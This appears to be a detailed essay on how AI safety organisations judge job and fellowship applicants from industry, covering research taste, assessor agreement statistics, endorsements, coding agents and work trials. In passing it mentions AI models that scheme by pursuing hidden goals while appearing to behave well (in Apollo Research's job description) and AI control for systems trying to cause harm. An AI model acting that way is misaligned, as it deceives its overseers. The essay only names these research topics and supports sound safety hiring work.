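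The payments engineer could make a strong case for the evaluation job by describing how they traced a fault through the logs of an unfamiliar system or removed a performance bottleneck. Those examples would show very little for a research science job. A quant researcher might do better there by explaining how they noticed a flaw in a method, such as finding that a strategy looked profitable only because of an accident of the data. The quant would still have to learn the safety literature and understand what METR is trying to find out. Someone from an AI lab may need less preparation. Under the older advertisement, applicants can offer professional experience of making a large model's training or use more efficient instead of a publication.

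Applicants don't have to rely on these stories, because METR evaluates people mainly through work tests, usually with an in-person trial as well. The advertisements suggest that METR expects some applicants to be strong in one skill and weak in another, but they don't show how often that happens.

### Neel Nanda's research task

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, asks applicants to his MATS stream to do a small research project. In the round that closed in August 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then sent him a write-up. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary.

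Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. It states a hypothesis, presents evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. He looks for taste, but also for technical skill, clear writing and scepticism.

About 32 applicants then do a five-week online programme, which ends with two weeks of full-time research in pairs. The eight or so with the best projects continue to 12 weeks of in-person research. The next round also had a five-week phase for about 32 people, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on the mathematics mailing list DMANET.

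This process gives a former engineer or quant more chances to show taste than METR's job descriptions or MATS's single scenario. Suppose an applicant trains a lie detector on a model's internal activity and gets 80 percent accuracy. A quant who is used to false patterns might check whether answer length alone works equally well. If it does, dropping the original idea and explaining why would be good evidence of taste. An engineer could show the same judgment, but building an elegant tool to run the detector would mostly show execution skill.

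Applicants can study for as long as they like beforehand, and Nanda strongly encourages them to use AI tools. That makes it easier for someone without research experience to compete and probably makes coding speed less important. But the task still measures taste and execution together. If a write-up reaches no conclusion, the applicant may have chosen a hopeless problem or may have been too slow on a good one. Nanda provides a long list of suggested problems, and anyone who picks from it is relying partly on his taste. An engineer with a full-time job may also find it harder than a student to spare 12 hours.

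Nanda has listed the backgrounds of 33 people from four recent cohorts. Five were former software engineers and two were quant traders, together about a fifth of the total. Seven were undergraduates. Almost all the fellows in recent cohorts had published a conference paper as joint first author, so most of the engineers and quants probably had too.

That is some of the best available evidence that people from industry can do well in empirical safety research. However, we don't know how many engineers and quants applied, and those who got in had already done well on the research task. They also worked under a supervisor who describes his main role as lending people his research taste. He says taste takes a long time to develop because the feedback is poor. Their papers are therefore much better evidence that they can carry out research than that they can choose good problems on their own.

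The task seems to find people MATS's application score misses. MATS identified 23 of Nanda's trainees among its summer 2026 applicants. Nine passed the application-score stage, and streams ranked five of them. The other 14 failed that stage, but streams ranked eight of them.

MATS's claim that the score correctly marked those 14 as below the bar is circular, because the score defines the bar. The rankings also aren't independent evidence that the score was wrong, since some may have come from Nanda. Others may have come from Conmy, who planned to interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda couldn't take. Conmy works for Nanda, so they may have similar taste.

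### Do taste scores only measure agreement with the assessor?

In any test of research taste that relies on an expert's opinion, the expert could be wrong about which research direction is better and mark a candidate down unfairly. A low score on a coding test is easier to check, because the candidate can see that the program failed.

Safety researchers disagree a lot about research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience to score 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four people scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

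Agreement across all 353 comparisons was 49 percent, so discussion doesn't seem to have been enough to produce a consensus. Agreement was 68 percent for the 65 comparisons in which researchers still held their preferences with strong confidence after the discussion. For the final set of 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which raised agreement to 77 percent.

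We can use these figures to estimate how reliable an assessor might be. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53 percent implies that q is about 0.62, and agreement of 68 percent implies 0.80. These estimates are optimistic because researchers who share a mistaken belief will agree without being right.

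Suppose an applicant with good taste picks the better proposal 75 percent of the time and a weaker applicant does so 55 percent of the time. If the answer key comes from an assessor who is right 62 percent of the time, the stronger applicant will match it 56 percent of the time and the weaker one 51 percent. A team would need roughly 830 comparisons for that gap to reach two standard errors. It would need about 130 with a key that is 80 percent accurate, and about 45 with a perfect key. One person's opinion of one scenario is therefore a very noisy measure of taste, even if that person is a fairly good assessor.

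People from industry may do worst on a test like this. A recent graduate who has read a mentor's papers can guess which techniques the mentor likes, while the payments engineer has to judge the proposal on its merits. When Baig and colleagues gave AI models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often relied on similar shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher favoured. MATS could test for this by checking whether applicants with more AI safety experience get higher taste scores, although a correlation could also mean that experience improves taste.

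Some of the researchers in the study disagreed for reasons other than preference. Some had misread a proposal, which discussion can fix. Others disagreed about how well a technique would work, which experiments can sometimes settle. A hiring team can reduce both problems by having two people grade each answer separately and by giving credit for the applicant's reasons as well as the conclusion.

A test of agreement with the assessor can suit a team whose lead has a settled agenda and little time, because someone who would usually make the same choices as the lead can work without much supervision. It is riskier for a team that wants a new agenda, because it could reject the person who notices what the lead has missed.

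Another approach compares people's choices with what happens later. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI agents anticipate the problems and methods that a research community goes on to choose. The standard is the whole community's choices instead of one assessor's judgment. But a whole field can be wrong, and *IdeaTaste* states explicitly that a close match doesn't imply better research.

Experimental results are a more objective standard. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers in natural language processing (building systems that work with text) predicted which idea would work better in each of 45 pairs from their own areas. The majority vote of five experts was right for 22 pairs (48.9 percent), while an AI system was right for 64.4 percent. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34 to 64 percent. Of the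 experts, 68 percent had published on the topic they judged, so a publication record evidently doesn't guarantee that someone can predict results. The recent graduate's paper therefore isn't strong evidence of this part of taste either.

*TasteVal* (2026) comes closest to separating taste from execution. It divides the work between a "Researcher", who chooses experiments, and a "Coder", who carries them out. A Researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to use computing power to run it. The separation is imperfect because the Coder can implement the same description in slightly different ways and get different scores. *rTaste* (2026) has AI agents propose five cheap experiments that build on an existing paper, and runs them all. An experiment counts as useful only if its outcome isn't obvious in advance.

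These tests are for AI systems, but a safety team could adapt them for applicants. It could describe 20 experiments whose results it knows but hasn't published, and ask applicants which ones they would run and what they would expect to find. An engineer, a quant and a graduate could all take the test without writing code, and they could do well without agreeing with the assessor's predictions. The test would still miss the part of taste that is hardest to test, which is judging whether a result is worth pursuing. An applicant might correctly predict that a new training method will halve a model's rate of lying on a benchmark, but the result can't show whether that benchmark was worth improving.

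## What hiring managers at safety teams say they rely on

Most measurements of safety researchers so far come from how MATS picks its own fellows. MATS has also held two rounds of interviews to ask employers and funders what they want.

*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) is based on 31 anonymous interviews that yams (a pseudonym), Carson Jones and colleagues held with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. For the follow-up, John Teichman of MATS Research held 23 interviews in late 2025, mostly with team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers.

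Both studies summarise impressions, and neither tracked how anyone did after joining a team. They rarely report how many people made a claim. Teichman conducted and analysed all the 2025 interviews alone, and another analyst might have drawn different conclusions. MATS also has a stake in the answers, because it runs the kind of fellowship that the 2025 study calls crucial for hiring.

### Who teams wanted in 2024

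Yams and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Iterators are strong empiricists who run many experiments quickly. Connectors link experiments to theory and create new research agendas. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but do the most good by managing people and projects.

An engineer from industry will usually most resemble an Iterator. According to yams and colleagues, nearly all Iterators had first proved themselves in another field, often as productive engineers in industry or academia. This covers only people who switched successfully, and we don't know how many engineers tried and failed. The study also warned that Iterators hired from outside the field could need six months or more of extra training.

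Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong machine learning background, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Nearly all their jobs also required excellent software skills, because their codebases were so large that many developers would struggle to work in them. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff preferred Iterators to pure machine learning engineers. Most of these organisations existed to pursue one founder's ideas, so they had little use for Connectors. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. A co-author of the study said in the comments that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

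A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a good objection to using the answers to judge what the field needs, because people who might start new organisations don't show up in the hiring plans of existing ones. The objection matters less to an engineer who wants a job at an existing team.

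Another commenter, apparently from Anthropic's interpretability team, thought the study understated the value of research engineers. They said the team's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which identified millions of interpretable features in a Claude model, would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. But they also said that manager was the team's most important open role and was hard to fill.

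Management experience may therefore be the most underrated part of a big-tech CV. According to the study, organisations often succeed in hiring Amplifiers with little previous exposure to AI safety, but doing so is nearly impossible for Connectors. One author estimated that each manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* said that someone who had managed and grown a team of more than 30 people could make a big difference at a top safety organisation, even without much direct experience of AI. The article draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, so it isn't fully independent support. If our payments engineer spent two of those five years managing people, a growing team may be more interested in that than in their coding experience.

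Several interviewees at growing organisations also said people with strong research taste tended to be worse at collaborative skills such as compromise. Selection could produce this pattern even if research taste and collaborative skills were unrelated, as it did with coding and judgment in the C + 2R example.

### How scarce supervision makes teams selective

By late 2025, the main constraint that technical organisations described was a shortage of senior people to supervise everyone else. Even with money to hire, each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring fell. (Some larger organisations had the opposite problem, with time to supervise more people but no permission to hire them.)

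Teams put so much weight on independence because supervision time is limited. Suppose a research lead has 12 hours a week for supervision. A hire who needs close direction takes six of those hours and one who works independently takes two, so the lead can support two people of the first kind or six of the second. Even if each closely supervised person produced twice as much as an independent one, the two of them would produce only two-thirds as much as the six independent people.

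Our payments engineer has probably learned to solve software problems without much help, but may still need the lead to explain which experiment to run next and why, and the lead has little time for that.

Redwood Research is an example of a team that grew before its leaders knew what they wanted to do. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt say it started in mid-2021 with about six staff and planned to double its technical staff every six months. A year later, it had about 20 people, including interns. It then became pessimistic about its interpretability research, and other projects went badly. By the time it wrote its first paper on AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm), it had four full-time staff.

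Greenblatt recalled one project where the people who joined weren't very productive, probably because it was short of ideas rather than labour. More strong engineers probably wouldn't have fixed that. Shlegeris concluded that an organisation should work out what it wants to do, and what kind of people it wants to be good at using, before it hires a lot of them. Their account suggests that a bad result at a safety organisation isn't always the employee's fault, but they don't give the backgrounds of the people who left, so we can't tell from it whether former industry engineers did better or worse than others.

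### Why endorsements beat credentials

According to MATS Research, the best evidence for teams that can't risk a bad hire is having worked directly with the candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Managers considered either one much more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as one manager put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

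An invented example shows how much the source of the praise can matter. Suppose 10 percent of applicants would do well in the job:

- A professor praises every student, strong or weak. The chance that a praised applicant would do well is still 10 percent.
- A famous employer appears on the CVs of 40 percent of the strong applicants and 25 percent of the others. The chance for someone with that employer rises to 15 percent.
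- A safety researcher gives a top recommendation to 60 percent of the strong applicants they have worked with and 10 percent of the others. The chance for someone they recommend rises to 40 percent.

A manager at Google might be as discerning as the safety researcher, but the hiring team can't tell how generously that manager praises people. It can partly solve this by asking the manager for a comparison, such as how many engineers they have managed and how many were better than the applicant.

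Endorsements miss people whom nobody in the field knows. If only 20 percent of the strong applicants in the example had worked with a safety researcher, a team that considered only people with a top recommendation would miss 88 percent of the strong applicants. The lack of an endorsement is almost no evidence that an engineer coming straight from industry is weak. MATS applicants with a safety referee were more likely to be chosen but didn't clearly do better afterwards, so MATS's own data don't settle how well endorsements work.

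Location affects who gets endorsed. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that a lot of useful knowledge spreads only in person, in shared offices in places such as Berkeley and London. He called moving to the San Francisco Bay Area a "no-brainer" for anyone in the United States who wants a technical safety job. Constellation, which runs one of those offices, requires two references for its Astra fellowship and encourages applicants to include one from its own network. It also assesses applicants with a coding test, work tests and an interview.

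AI-written applications may be making personal connections more important. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that the large number of AI-assisted applications had made his team less likely to advertise jobs openly. A question meant to detect AI-written applications had also flagged about 5 percent of the human-written ones. If other teams react in the same way, engineers with good CVs but no contacts will have fewer chances to apply.

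### Research and implementation at AI companies

MATS Research found that leading AI companies treat safety research and implementation as separate jobs. Researchers explore and test new ideas, and implementers build them into the models customers use. A change that reduces harmful answers mustn't make those models worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right.

Shah told Wiblin in an interview that Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to satisfy perhaps 100 such requirements, and that a change intended to improve the model on one can unexpectedly make it worse on others. If a change had an independent 1 percent chance of harming performance on each of 100 requirements, there would be only a 37 percent chance that it harmed none of them.

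Implementation jobs require senior software engineering skills, so big-tech experience should count most there. But these jobs are also the hardest to get from outside, because companies fill them largely from their own engineering staff, who already know the systems. An engineer who already works on a lab's models has a big advantage over an equally good one from a payments company.

Here is how a hiring manager might read the same CVs for the two jobs, going by these descriptions:

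| On the CV | For an implementation job | For a research job |
|---|---|---|
| Five years on a payments system | Strong evidence, if the engineer made risky changes to a large shared system | Good evidence of coding skill, but little evidence of judgment |
| Three years training models at an AI lab | Very strong evidence, especially at the same lab | Strong evidence, if the person chose some of the experiments |
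| Four years as a quant researcher | Weak evidence, unless the quant also maintained production code | Some evidence of judgment, if the quant chose which ideas to test and drop |
| One small paper on lie detection | Very little evidence | Good evidence, if the graduate chose the question |

Suppose the payments engineer's best achievement was moving the whole system to a new database without an outage. A manager hiring an implementer should be impressed, because the engineer changed one part of a complicated system while protecting everything that depended on it. A manager hiring a researcher would learn that the engineer is careful and competent, but would still need to see how the engineer handles an open question. That manager might learn more from a short write-up of an experiment the engineer designed than from the migration.

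Fellows often lack skills that industry teaches. The managers in the 2025 study said technical candidates often couldn't find their way around a large production codebase, coordinate with other teams, or judge whether code needs to last for a week or for years. But the study described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

Shah said that over the previous year or two, even his team had come to need more people who want to "do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. The team therefore gave more weight to software engineering relative to machine learning research. He still wanted research taste, because implementers have to build good evaluations and avoid overfitting to them. He also said that Google DeepMind's security team was hiring engineers to work on AI control, so some of this work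 goes to people who aren't already on a safety team.

### What coding agents do to the value of an engineering record

The managers MATS interviewed in 2025 said that senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than junior ones. Senior engineers notice when a model has designed something badly and tell it how to fix it, while junior engineers more often accept the result, which the team later has to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and more people with research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems.

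If the managers are right, automation raises the value of years spent reviewing designs and rejecting bad ones, which they say they still need, and lowers the value of years spent turning detailed specifications into code, which AI now does for much of the industry. It also hurts recent graduates whose research judgment is still developing, because they could once get onto a team by coding quickly.

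These are managers' impressions, and neither study measured how much senior and junior engineers gained from the tools. Senior engineers were presumably more productive before they had the tools, so a manager could easily credit the tools with that difference.

Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the everyday experimental work. MATS replied in the comments that labs still wanted Iterators, but were increasingly looking for ones who were partly Connectors or at least had extreme research taste, which would hurt the hiring prospects of a strong engineer with no research ideas.

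That forecast calls for caution because the 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs and MATS hasn't formally checked how well its first study held up. Shah also described the opposite trend on his team, whose needs had been shifting from ideas towards implementation. Both could be right, since Google DeepMind already had a long list of improvements to make, and as AI gets better at making them, the shortage could move back to ideas. A smaller organisation without such a list might reach that point sooner.

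In a 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind's safety team said it mostly cares how productive people will be with strong coding agents. Candidates can use agents in all its engineering interviews, and the team expects most who choose not to will fail. The interviews directly test skill with agents, which can't be judged from an older work record. Someone who was an excellent engineer at Google until 2024, but has barely used agents since, could do worse than a less experienced person who uses them every day.

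### What teams ask for in their job postings

In February 2025, Google DeepMind invited strong software engineers with some machine learning background to apply to its safety team. The 2026 post says applicants don't necessarily need to be experienced researchers, because some roles depend more on engineering, but researchers must be fairly skilled engineers. The first interview is short and doesn't reward a lot of practice, and there are no standard algorithm puzzles, so people who have drilled for big-tech interviews should have less of an advantage.

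The team finds it especially hard to tell from a CV whether someone shares its concern about extreme risks from AI, so it tells applicants without relevant job experience to explain why they want to switch. For an engineer from industry, an honest paragraph about motivation may help more than another line about a past project.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing to behave well), says it doesn't require industry experience. In *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), Apollo asked for experience designing and running experiments, which could come from academia, industry or independent work. In *Research Scientist/Engineer* (2026), it left research experience out of its key requirements and said ideal candidates would have shipped and maintained production Python code. That looks like a move towards engineers, but the jobs also differ.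 The earlier one included research into why models scheme, while the later one concentrates on evaluating models quickly before companies release them. For both, Apollo used a take-home test of about two and a half hours and interviews that closely resemble the job.

Redwood Research asks technical applicants for experience with machine learning and software engineering, without mentioning any kind of employer. According to Redwood's *Member of Technical Staff*, its researchers often run into engineering problems, such as coordinating many isolated software environments so that many AI agents can work in parallel. A payments engineer might find such problems familiar. Redwood wants its MATS fellows to be fast at machine learning experiments, thoughtful and articulate about AI safety, and strong at quantitative reasoning, according to MATS's *Redwood Research*. A quant probably meets the last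 requirement but would have to demonstrate the other two.

The UK government's AI Security Institute shows how much the answer can vary within one employer. Its 2026 jobs include general software engineering (AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer*), work on whether people can still monitor advanced models (AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*), and an alignment "red team", which looks for weaknesses in safety methods (*(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*):

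| Job | Engineering experience | Research experience |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Production-quality code, especially in Python | None required, though work alongside a world-class research team helps |
| Research engineer, model transparency | Production-quality code and systems that support machine learning research | Work within or in support of a research team |
| Research scientist, model transparency | Code for machine learning experiments | Hands-on research on language models, and good research taste |
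| Engineer or scientist, alignment red team | At least a year of professional programming | A substantial completed project in AI safety, security or alignment |

The payments engineer could apply for the first job today, but would need to complete a safety project before applying for the last. Both model transparency jobs also require a track record of relevant, high-quality work, such as papers, blog posts or other public contributions. A quant whose firm keeps everything secret would struggle to show one, however good their work was. These requirements may be flexible, since the Institute encourages people to apply to the model transparency team even if they're unsure whether they qualify. In another research engineer posting, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, the Institute's parent department, listed AI safety research experience only as desirable.

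The Institute's software engineering job posting comes closest to giving credit for a famous employer. It lists experience with a world-class research team, "e.g. in a top-3 lab", among the things that may make someone a good fit. But this credits working with researchers, so someone whose job at the same company was far from research would have a weaker claim.

Funders seem to put more weight on the proposed project and on references than on work history. In 2024, funders of independent researchers told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a few established research directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund offer grants to people changing careers, and that an easy way for researchers to get into funders' networks is to publish an excellent paper and get a great reference from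 a top researcher. An engineer who wants six months of funding would therefore probably do better to propose extending a known researcher's work, ideally with that researcher's support, than to rely on a famous employer.

### Work trials

Managers told MATS Research that they wanted to watch candidates do realistic work for longer before hiring them. Some proposed four-week work trials purely for assessment. These would produce less research than a three-month fellowship but could screen four to five times as many people. That would also require larger cohorts, since only three four-week trials fit into 12 weeks.

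Testing more people can make up for a less accurate test. Let v be the correlation between trial ratings and later performance, and let e(n) be the expected highest value among n random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If a team hires the highest-rated of n candidates, that person's expected performance is

v × e(n)

standard deviations above the average candidate. For 10 candidates e(n) is 1.54, and for 40 it is 2.16. If a three-month trial had a v of 0.6, the best of 10 would be about 0.92 standard deviations above average. A four-week trial of 40 people would do just as well with a v of only 0.43. This assumes that the extra 30 candidates are as good as the first 10, which won't be true if the team already invites the most promising people first.

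A short trial probably also suits implementation jobs better than research jobs. Four weeks is plenty of time to see whether someone writes good code, responds to criticism and gets experiments running. But if three months is often too short to judge independence, four weeks must be worse. A team hiring a researcher could at least leave the first week open and ask candidates to choose an experiment and defend the choice.

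MATS Research also suggests having mentors fill in a standard evaluation for every fellow, covering research taste, execution speed, communication and independence. This would give employers more specific information than general praise does. But mentors' existing ratings mostly rise and fall together, so a rating for taste may not reflect a separate judgment of it. Asking mentors for an example would help, such as a time when the fellow dropped an idea and turned out to be right.

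Trials also take up senior staff's time for supervision, which teams are short of. If each person needs two hours of supervision a week, 40 people on four-week trials would need 320 hours, compared with 240 hours for 10 people on 12-week projects. The gap is probably larger in practice, since newcomers need the most help in their first few weeks.

Trials also suit some candidates better than others. The recent graduate may be free for a month, while the payments engineer might have to use up a year's holiday or resign without a job offer. A team that requires a full-time trial of everyone may lose many experienced applicants. It could instead use trials only for the few applicants it can't otherwise decide about, pay them properly, and let those with jobs work part-time over a longer period. The payments engineer is a good candidate for a trial because they don't yet have a reference from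 anyone in AI safety, and a trial could provide one.
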